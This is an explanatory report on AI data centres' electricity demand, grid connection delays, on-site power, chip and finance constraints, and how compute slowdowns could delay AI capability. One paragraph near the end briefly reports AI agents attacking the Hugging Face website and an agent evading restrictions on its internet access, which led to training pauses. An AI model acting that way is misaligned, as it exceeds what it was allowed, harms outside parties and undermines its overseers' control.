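| Big technology companies' spending keeps growing 40% a year | 100 GW | 50 GW |
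| Their spending grows only 5% a year | 60 GW | 30 GW |

The starting point of 10 GW now looks too low. Even at 70% growth, it would have become only 17 GW a year later, well short of the 30 GW in Epoch AI's later count. That count covers more manufacturers and includes a larger allowance for overhead, which probably explains some of the difference.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a higher figure of 100 GW for the United States by 2030 if the trend continues. For comparison, all of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. If half of the 30 GW was in the United States, reaching 100 GW by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 46% a year. Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power requirements have been roughly doubling every year, so 100 GW would be possible even if growth slowed a lot.

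The IEA's main projection is much lower, with AI-focused data centres using 465 TWh worldwide in 2030, an average of about 53 GW. Part of the gap arises because the 100 GW figure measures capacity rather than average use, but this can't explain all of it, since the 100 GW covers only one country. Our World in Data notes that some critics consider the IEA among the most conservative forecasters of AI demand.

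### Training, experiments and serving users

AI companies use electricity for training new models, for experiments and for inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the three took roughly equal shares, but the evidence is thin. One report put OpenAI's projected spending for 2024 at $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing. Inference took about 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning in the years before 2022, and about 70% of the power Facebook used for it.

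Inference probably uses most of AI's electricity, according to Our World in Data, which points out that training Grok 4 used only about 0.2% of the total for 2025. But Ostrovsky reports that companies use many times as much computing on experiments, failed attempts and models they never release as on final training runs. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research and development computing. Several companies also train large models each year, so development as a whole uses far more than 0.2% of AI's electricity.

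Companies have an economic reason to keep using substantial computing power for both training and inference. They can improve a model by training it longer or by letting it think longer about each answer. If they neglect one of these, adding a little computing there will usually help more than adding the same amount to the other. EPRI cites a theoretical analysis that uses similar reasoning and concludes that companies should divide their computing about equally between the two. The split would change if training runs stopped growing while the number of users continued to rise.

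AI agents are the main reason inference could grow quickly. A typical chatbot query uses about 0.3 Wh, less than a microwave uses in two seconds. Our World in Data cites IEA estimates that an agent request involving reasoning uses about 50 Wh, over 150 times as much, counting only the AI chips. Agents read more text, use more computing to reason about it and write longer outputs. An agent fixing a program may read many files and work through several possible causes before changing a line of code.

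ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If each of them sent ten ordinary queries a day, the average power needed would be 125 MW, less than that of the site where xAI trained Grok 4. If each gave agents ten reasoning tasks a day instead, the average would be about 21 GW, two-thirds of the combined power capacity of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Few people use agents that much yet, and better chips and models should reduce the energy per task. But even a tenth of that use would need about 2 GW.

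Inference is easier to place than training. Each request needs relatively few chips, so a company can spread the work over many medium-sized sites and send some requests to wherever power is available. Growth in the use of AI agents would therefore raise total demand for electricity without requiring sites as enormous as those for training.

### Spreading a 10 GW run over 23 sites

If a single training run needs 4 GW or more in 2030, it won't fit into any site on Epoch AI's list for 2028, but it could be divided between sites. Epoch AI sketched how to do this for a run 100 times as large as Grok 4's. The larger run would need about 10 GW with today's GB200 racks. The design has 23 data centres spread from Illinois to Georgia, each next to an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. About 4,800 km of optical fibre connects them in a ring.

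Every site has a copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data:

1. Each site processes its share of a large batch of text and calculates a gradient, which shows how the weights should change to fit that text.
2. The sites send their gradients around the ring and add them together.
3. Each site makes the same changes to its copy, so all the copies stay identical, and the next batch begins.

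The sites don't have to exchange the training text during the run, only the gradients. These are still huge, because a gradient has one number for every weight. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion weights. At 16 bits per number, every link in the ring has to carry about 1.15×10¹⁵ bits for each batch. The links in the design transmit 6×10¹⁵ bits a second, 30 times as much as a large transatlantic cable, and light needs 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre. One exchange therefore takes:

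$$\frac{72\times10^{12} \times 16}{6\times10^{15}} + 4{,}800 \times 5\times10^{-6} \approx 0.19 + 0.02 \approx 0.22 \text{ seconds}$$

Processing a batch takes about 4.8 seconds, so even if the chips did nothing while the gradients travelled, a 100-day training run would take less than five days longer. In practice, the sites could send some of the gradient while still calculating the rest.

The network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion and the racks another $150 billion, so the network adds less than 0.2% to the total.

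The slowdown estimate depends on very large batches. Extrapolating from smaller experiments, Epoch AI assumes 1.1 billion tokens per batch, about 17 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. If the best batch size were half that, the sites would have to exchange gradients twice as often, and the slowdown could reach 9%. Doubling the capacity of the links would bring it back to about 5%. At Epoch AI's prices, this would add only roughly $150 million, because most of the cost of fibre is digging the trenches.

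Companies have already done something similar on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini models across data centres in several metropolitan areas, and Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights at two sites 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's hypothetical model is over 200 times as large as Nvidia's and would be trained at 23 sites instead of two, so the engineering would be much harder. Each link adds a possible point of failure, and the company would need permits for fibre across many states. A future training method might also require more communication than the links could handle. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among sites, because each can generate and score answers mostly on its own.

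For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer the largest single sites they can get and to link sites only when they have to. Its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes Microsoft, Google and other large companies preparing to link sites by building connected ones of about 1 GW each, ten of which could share a 10 GW training run.

Dividing a training run among several data centres makes it easier to find sites but doesn't reduce the total power needed. The gas plants in Epoch AI's design have spare capacity because many of them run mainly when demand peaks. At those times, the data centres would have to cut back or find electricity elsewhere. Epoch AI also doubts that these plants could supply as much power as the design requires.

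## How data centres get electricity, and whether it holds them back

A developer can build a data centre in one to two years, but getting a gigawatt of electricity to it often takes longer. Someone has to check that the grid can carry the power, strengthen it where it can't, and build enough power stations. Many developers now try to avoid these steps. Analysts disagree about how far electricity supply limits the growth of computing power.

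### From request to operation

Suppose a developer asks in January 2027 to connect a one-gigawatt site. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* describes a process that is roughly the same on every major US grid:

1. The grid operator simulates the network at peak demand with the new site added, to find lines and equipment that would overload. It then estimates the cost of upgrading them.
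2. If the developer accepts the cost, the operator works out how to connect the site physically and gives a second quote.
3. The developer signs a connection agreement, and the utility starts building the upgrades.

Meanwhile, power companies may have to build new plants, and the developer needs transformers to reduce the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives waiting times for the equipment and for the most congested grids. The two medians in this table come from Works in Progress and mainly describe power plants, which have a separate but similar queue:

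| Step | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Request to signed agreement (US median, 2023) | 34 months |
| Whole connection process for a US power plant (median, 2023) | 55 months, up from under 20 in 2005 |
| Grid connection in congested areas | up to 5–10 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| Building the data centre | 1–2 years |

Many of these waits overlap, so the longest one determines when the data centre opens. At the median pace, the developer would sign an agreement in late 2029, almost a year after finishing the building, and the utility would only then start the upgrades.

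Utilities also postpone the dates they promise. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes utilities that offer, say, 500 MW for 2027 and later delay it to 2029 because they can't get transformers or high-voltage breakers. The utility often pays no penalty, even when the developer has committed billions of dollars.

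### Speculative requests and repeated studies

Developers have withdrawn 72% of the grid connection requests they have made since 2000, according to Works in Progress. Some apply before they have customers, and others ask to connect the same project in several places to see which is cheapest. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that in mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW, 68% of them from developers who didn't control any land for the site. Long waits give developers a reason to apply early and submit several requests, which makes the queue longer.

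Withdrawals also force operators to repeat their studies. If the first project in a queue needs a new power line, the study for the second assumes the line will exist. When the first developer pulls out, nobody builds the line, and the operator has to study the second project again. One 242 MW wind farm was already running when a repeated study raised its share of upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million. Operators now study projects in groups, so one withdrawal matters less, and many charge larger deposits.

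The size of a connection queue is a poor guide to real demand, as Texas shows. Large users' requests to connect to the grid run by ERCOT, which covers most of the state, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. By August they totalled more than 474 GW, about five times the grid's record demand, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it provisionally put 66 GW in its top category and excluded 302 GW from its first group study.

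### Gas turbines on site

The quickest alternative to waiting for a grid connection is to generate power at the data centre. When xAI opened its Memphis site in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Many were small enough to arrive by truck, and xAI rented them to avoid the wait for new ones. Ostrovsky reports that xAI got a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days. Once a 150 MW grid connection was ready, xAI used the turbines less.

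The turbines that made this speed possible reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nearby levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory diseases, rose sharply. Getting permits can also use up much of the time that on-site power saves. Pandey and colleagues say an air permit can take a year or more even in Texas, and that permitting for on-site power delayed one of the gigawatt-scale sites that Oracle is building for OpenAI's Stargate project.

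A site without a grid connection also needs spare turbines. The IEA puts a turbine's availability at 85% to 95% of the year. If a one-gigawatt site had 20 turbines of 50 MW, each available 95% of the time, all 20 would be working only 36% of the time. With 26 turbines, the site would run short only when at least seven were out of action:

$$\sum_{k=7}^{26} \binom{26}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\; 0.95^{\,26-k} \approx 0.0002$$

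That is about two hours a year. If each turbine were available only 85% of the time, 26 would fall short 8% of the time, and the developer would need about 34 to keep shortfalls under half an hour a year. These numbers fit the IEA's estimate that a one-gigawatt site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines or more. The calculation is valid only if turbines fail independently, but a fault in a shared gas pipeline could stop all of them at once.

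The spares make on-site power expensive. The IEA estimates $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour (MWh) with the less reliable turbines, compared with as little as $60 for large industrial users of the grid in Texas and Louisiana. However, AI companies increasingly accept interruptions. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, many of Meta's AI data centres aim to run only 99% of the time and have no backup generators. Twenty-four of the more reliable turbines would be enough to meet that standard.

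Forecasts for on-site gas power differ widely. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of capacity worldwide by 2030, enough to meet 9 to 20 GW of demand after subtracting spare generators. Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to power well over half of new US data centres from 2028, and developers to buy over 50 GW of equipment a year by 2029.

One reason for the gap is that the two forecasts assume very different demand. The IEA's main projection is that about 20 GW of AI servers will be added worldwide in 2030, not counting power for cooling, while SemiAnalysis expects 84 GW of new data centres that year in the United States alone. At roughly $30 billion per gigawatt, the 84 GW would cost about $2.5 trillion, 3.5 times what the largest data-centre companies planned to spend in 2026. To reach that, spending would have to grow about 37% a year for four years. This is possible, since spending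 was due to grow 75% in 2026, but AI revenue would have to keep rising very fast.

So far, construction fits the IEA's caution better. Its analysts used satellite images to track 50 GW of planned on-site plants. In February 2026, developers had not started work on 75% of that capacity. Another 10% was in site preparation, 11% had visible buildings, and about 5% was complete. But small engines and fuel cells are quick to install, so later projects could move faster than these images suggest.

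### Batteries, solar and nuclear power

Batteries help with sudden changes in demand. When thousands of chips start a calculation together, a site's power use can jump; in one case the IEA cites, it rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A gas turbine derived from a jet engine needs about a minute to change its output by half its capacity, so batteries cover the difference. Most can supply power for only two to four hours, though, so they can't replace a power station during a long shortage.

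Solar panels are cheap and quick to make, but they average only 15% to 25% of their maximum output. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that a one-gigawatt data centre running only on solar power would need 4 to 7 GW of panels, plus batteries for the night. With panels that follow the sun, the solar farm could need 20,000 acres and 30,000 workers. With fixed panels, it might need more panels but only 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers.

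Solar farms also do little for a grid that is short of power on winter evenings. Grid planners therefore count only the part of a plant's capacity that they can rely on when power is scarce. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the shares that PJM, the largest US grid operator, uses: 95% for nuclear, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. By that measure, replacing one gigawatt of reliable capacity takes nearly 8 GW of solar panels.

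Nuclear plants run day and night, but new ones will arrive too late to help much this decade. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner hopes to restart in 2027. Amazon has a contract for up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant, which is already running, so the contract alone adds no electricity to the grid. Technology companies have also announced plans for 45 GW of small modular reactors, which would be assembled from factory-made parts. The IEA expects the first of these around 2030, and CSIS expects no significant contribution from them before the mid-2030s.

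### Switching off at peak hours

Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand is highest. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. A data centre that cut its use during peak hours could therefore connect with fewer new plants and lines.

A Duke University study estimated that if data centres cut their use by 0.25%, the US grid would have room for another 76 GW. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay describes this as switching off for 0.25% of the time, about 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky describes it as using 0.25% less energy over the year, which could also mean running at half power for 44 hours. Either way, the estimate depends on data centres cutting their use when the grid is under strain. It also doesn't guarantee a spare gigawatt at any particular site, since a local line or transformer may already be full.

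Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI data centre earns $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year. At that rate, 22 hours of downtime would cost only about $25 million to $30 million per gigawatt, while opening six months earlier would bring in $5 billion to $6 billion. Developers with batteries or generators might not have to stop computing at all.

The main obstacle is that many grids have no established way to approve such an arrangement. Ontiveros and colleagues think flexible demand could free tens of gigawatts but expect commercial and regulatory problems to slow its use. In July 2026, ERCOT introduced rules for flexible demand. One would let a 1,000 MW site with its own generators connect if it agreed never to draw more than 100 MW from the grid. Another lets ERCOT order a site to reduce its use when power lines are congested. Three weeks later, ERCOT paused the group study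 meant to put these rules into practice.

### The dispute over power and money

In a 2025 paper, CSIS called electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. It reported that the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough power for the chips they already had, and that waits for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, had reached seven years.

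SemiAnalysis makes a similar case by calculating the grid's spare capacity:

$$\text{spare capacity} = \text{reliable supply} - \text{peak demand} - \text{required reserve}$$

Ontiveros and colleagues find that spare capacity beyond the reserve is already close to zero nationally and will turn negative by 2027. In PJM's auction for 2027–28, suppliers offered about 6.5 GW less than the grid needed for its full reserve. A grid with such a shortfall can't safely take on a large new user that needs power at all hours, though it won't necessarily have blackouts, because the reserve is a safety margin. This finding is compatible with the Duke estimate, which concerns users that don't need power at peak times.

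Epoch AI disagrees, arguing in a December 2025 piece that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The main reason, according to Ostrovsky, is that electricity costs so much less than chips that anyone who can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

The cost comparison supports this. One gigawatt for a year at $100 per MWh costs:

$$1{,}000 \text{ MW} \times 8{,}760 \text{ h} \times \$100 \approx \$0.88 \text{ billion}$$

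With the same allowance for cooling and other equipment as in the training example, one gigawatt runs about 5,100 of Nvidia's 132 kW racks. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay prices a rack at $3.9 million and assumes that the chips last three years. Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW training run put the buildings at about $9 billion per gigawatt, which comes to $0.6 billion a year if they last 15 years:

| | Yearly cost for one gigawatt |
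|---|---|
| Chips | $6.6 billion |
| Buildings | $0.6 billion |
| Electricity at $100 per MWh | $0.9 billion |
| Electricity at $200 per MWh | $1.8 billion |

Doubling the price of electricity raises the total cost by only about 11%, or about 16% if the chips last five years instead of three. Leaving the chips idle for six months wastes about $3.3 billion worth of their useful life, which is enough to pay the extra $0.9 billion a year for electricity at the higher price for almost four years. This explains why xAI was willing to pay for rented turbines.

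So Epoch AI is right that the price of electricity won't stop developers. But CSIS and SemiAnalysis are mainly concerned with waiting times. They could still be right if paying more only moves scarce power from one buyer to another, without increasing the supply for several years.

### What money can't speed up

Paying more for gas turbines helps individual buyers more than the industry as a whole. US buyers ordered about 54 GW of turbines in 2025, just over 40% of the world's orders, so the worldwide total was roughly 130 GW. The leading manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 GW a year. The IEA could trace only about 10% of the US orders directly to data centres, so AI companies have many other buyers they could outbid. But a turbine that goes to a data centre may delay a power station somewhere else.

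Turbine makers could build more factories, and AI companies could easily pay for them. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that the three largest turbine makers expect to earn about $100 billion from 100 GW of turbines over five years. If customers paid twice as much, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of those companies' capital spending at the current rate.

However, turbine manufacturers remember how earlier booms ended. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, then demand collapsed. Its successor, GE Vernova, now plans to reach only 24 GW a year by 2028, using its existing factories. The supply of blades also limits production. According to Pandey and colleagues, four firms make nearly all the blades produced in the West, and they need rare metals and highly specialised workers. Guaranteed orders could persuade these companies to expand, but the new capacity would take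 years to build.

Other equipment can partly make up for the shortage of turbines. Gas engines like those used in ships take 15 to 24 months to arrive. Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, take only weeks to install but cost about twice as much as turbines. Ontiveros and colleagues say that such alternatives made the shortage much easier to overcome than many had feared.

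Transformers are harder to avoid, since even a site with its own generators needs some. SemiAnalysis estimates a wait of three to four years for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid, up from about 18 months in the past. Paying more can secure a place in the factory's schedule, but it doesn't remove the need for a grid study or for county approval of a power line.

Construction workers could also run short. More than 5,000 people work at the 1.2 GW Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 GW at once would take about 417,000 people. The United States has about 8 million construction workers but only 800,000 electricians, whom data centres need in large numbers. Higher pay can draw people away from other projects for a few years, and larger or partly factory-built data centres should need fewer workers per gigawatt.

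Even with unlimited electricity, AI companies would soon run out of chips. The IEA cites estimates that manufacturers can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, roughly the rate at which the IEA expects data centres to add them. Power and memory are therefore probably limiting growth at about the same level in much of the world, so increasing the supply of only one would not help much.

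### The Texas pause and local opposition

Texas had been one of the easiest places to build. Projects moved through the queue faster at ERCOT than at any other US grid operator, partly because ERCOT lets power plants connect before the utility has finished all the upgrades. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres that were trying to connect. ERCOT paused its group study the same day and stopped allowing data centres of 75 MW or more to start operating. On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

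The agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November, and SpaceX received one for a $24 billion project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. FOX 7 Austin reports that the audit was complete, but National Law Review explains that ERCOT had only finished gathering information about effects on communities. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. Its reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility regulators plan to discuss them a week later.

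The pause could last longer. Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passes new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. She takes office in January. Opposition had grown all year in both parties, over water, pollution and grid reliability.

Residents elsewhere object too. According to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*, the board of Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, voted in September to pause new data centre applications. The IEA cites a count of 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Several AI companies have promised to pay for grid upgrades, but this may not satisfy people who worry about noise or drought.

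Federal regulators are trying to speed up connections. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centres beside power plants. At the Department of Energy's direction, it also began work on a national rule for connecting users above 20 MW. In June 2026 it approved a faster track at PJM for power plants, with studies that take about ten months, but the plants still have to be built afterwards.

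The known delays don't amount to a general halt in data-centre growth. In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030. Its satellite tracking shows that the capacity of large AI data centres more than tripled in the 18 months before its 2026 report. But many data centres that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their electricity before demand surged, so they are weak evidence about sites applying now.

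### Electricity in China

China has far more room than the United States to expand its electricity supply. It generates more than twice as much electricity, its output has been growing over ten times as fast, and it leads the world in making transformers and solar panels. Its government can also direct new power plants to where data centres need them.

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). China has limited access to the best foreign chips, and SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to reduce the country's own chip production in 2026. Chinese officials have also warned against building too many data centres. For now, China is probably limited more by chips than by electricity, but its advantage in electricity would matter much more if it learned to make enough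 chips.

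## How slower growth in computing power would delay capability

If data centres can't get enough electricity, developers can't run as many chips, and the computing power available for training and research grows more slowly. How long this delays more capable AI depends on how much growth slows and how far better software can make up for missing hardware. Other inputs could also run short.

### The 2024 ranking of constraints

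In its 2024 study of scaling, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. That would lead to a run of about 2×10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. The study estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Expected by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
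| Power across linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Network delay | – | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

Network delay slows training because some steps can't happen at the same time. A model's layers calculate one after another, with chips exchanging results in between, and each batch of text has to wait for the one before. Bigger batches help only up to a point, so a very large model takes some minimum time to train, however many chips the developer has.

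Epoch AI expected power to run short first because it left the least room. The calculation started from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, whose chips needed 27 MW. A run on trend for 2030 would be 5,000 times as large. More efficient chips (4x), 8-bit numbers (2x) and longer training (3x) would together cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

$$27 \text{ MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{24} \approx 6 \text{ GW}$$

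US data centre power capacity might grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest developer had a third of this and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 GW, only a third more than it needed. By contrast, under the central estimate, chip supply would allow a run more than four times as large as the trend required.

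But the power limit came from utilities' growth forecasts, and Epoch AI thought power might be easier to expand than chip production. Many companies can build power plants, but only a few can make advanced chips. With three to five years' notice, power plant builders could probably add 100 GW.

The power forecast now looks too low. It started from 3 GW of AI data centres in North America at the end of 2023 and implied growth of 47% a year, which would have brought the total to 6.5 GW by the end of 2025. By then, the AI chips sold worldwide could draw about 30 GW, perhaps half of it in the United States. The two counts use different methods, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The chip forecast has been more accurate. It assumed AI chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year and new chips would get 44% faster each year, so the computing power sold would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year.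 According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

### Chips and finance as rivals to power

Electricity is no longer clearly the main limit on growth in computing power. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, said it would spend up to $56 billion in 2026 to expand, and its customers were still asking for more. Years-long waits for grid connections may delay one data centre while a lack of chips delays another.

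Money could also run short. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, these companies would have to borrow or use savings to keep expanding.

So far, lenders have been willing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme, got other companies to borrow nearly that amount on its behalf:

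- Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying.
- Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres with a total of 1.43 GW for computing equipment. Google guaranteed part of the rent.

Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it doesn't, so they regard Anthropic as a tolerable risk. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the main limit in the near term. But one company's success is limited evidence for the whole industry, and Broadcom and Google both profit from selling more chips. If AI revenue fell short, the guarantors' sales would fall just as their guarantees came due. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance over 20 GW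 this way by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, so 20 GW would cost $760 billion, about 15 times what lenders have provided for Anthropic's programme.

### The lead-time argument

Even with willing investors, larger projects take longer to build. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argues that this will slow the growth of computing power. Investors don't know how much a far larger cluster would earn, so they are likely to expand in steps and check the returns from each before paying for the next. The steps get slower because bigger investments require slower kinds of construction:

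| Main task | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

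Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. When the essay appeared, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2x a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

Fewer than two tenfold steps separate $15 billion from $1 trillion, so a delay of five years may seem too long. It arises because the extra waiting accumulates. Suppose OpenAI expands 2.2-fold at a time and the first expansion takes a year. Each expansion is about a third of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so each takes about four months longer than the previous one. Reaching $1 trillion takes five expansions and a third of a sixth:

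$$1 + 1.34 + 1.68 + 2.03 + 2.37 + 0.9 \approx 9.3 \text{ years}$$

Without the assumed extra year of waiting, the trillion-dollar cluster would take 5.3 years. The result depends heavily on that assumption. Elsewhere in the essay, Epoch AI gives the extra wait as eight months per tenfold step and calls four months plausible. In this calculation, eight months would put the cluster in 2033 and four months in 2032.

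The weakest assumption is that investors wait for the results of one expansion before funding the next. Lenders supported Anthropic's programme based on revenue it didn't yet have. Epoch AI accepts that better benchmarks could give investors an earlier indication of returns, and that developers can sometimes build much faster than usual, as xAI did in Memphis. The argument also concerns a company's total compute, so training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share.

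### Growth by late 2026

Compute spending at the two leading developers hasn't slowed since the essay appeared. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that this spending was growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, both faster than the 2.2x in the lead-time calculation. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

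The evidence from chip sales is less clear. The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023 and about 2.5x a year afterwards. This slowdown probably has little to do with lead times, since ChatGPT and a new generation of Nvidia chips caused an exceptional surge in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

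AI developers can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their share were 20% and their compute grew 4x a year while the world's grew 3x, they would have about 80% within five years. If world growth fell to 2.5x, in line with recent chip sales, they would reach that share in about three years.

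After that, for computing power at these companies to grow 4x a year, chip sales would have to grow about as fast. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so spending would have to grow about 2.7x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $7 trillion in 2029, roughly 7% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI itself greatly accelerates the economy. Without that acceleration, it still doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat.

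Some training stopped in 2026 for safety reasons rather than for lack of power. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access. Model releases are therefore a poor test of the lead-time argument for 2026, since a delay might have nothing to do with chips or electricity.

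### From compute to time horizon

To estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link compute to METR's time horizon. They start by assuming that the horizon, *Y*, depends on effective compute, the product of training compute, *C*, and software efficiency, *A*:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

Software improves because researchers run experiments, which also need compute, *E*. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to:

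$$\frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

Here *λ* sets how much more experiments help, and *β* sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves. If *E* stayed the same, *A* would keep rising, but more and more slowly. For software to improve at a steady rate, *E^λ* has to grow as fast as *A^β*. The growth rate of *A* therefore settles at *λ*/*β* times that of *E*.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute. Since both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they infer that the horizon always responds equally strongly to a given percentage increase in effective compute. This gives:

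$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}$$

The two *g*s are growth rates on a logarithmic scale, and *ε* measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. The estimate for *ε* is 0.454, so doubling training compute with the same software lengthens the horizon by 37%. For OpenAI, *λ*/*β* is estimated at 0.95. With these values, compute growth of 4x a year doubles the horizon every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

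The factors multiplying *g*_compute are constant, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Halving a growth rate means each doubling takes twice as long, as happens when growth slows from 4x a year to 2x.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the constant response on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share training methods but differ in compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after a correction for models trained on an inefficient amount of data. But most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top, so the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

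### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–30 rate and that compute per dollar would improve as before. In this scenario, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

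If computing power grows more slowly, a one-month time horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. The 80% horizon starts shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. Longer horizons would be delayed more for the same reason.

The delays would be longer if additional compute helps less and less, as the flattening line might suggest. In a version of the model with diminishing returns, a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two. Accounting for human researchers changes the result much less. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

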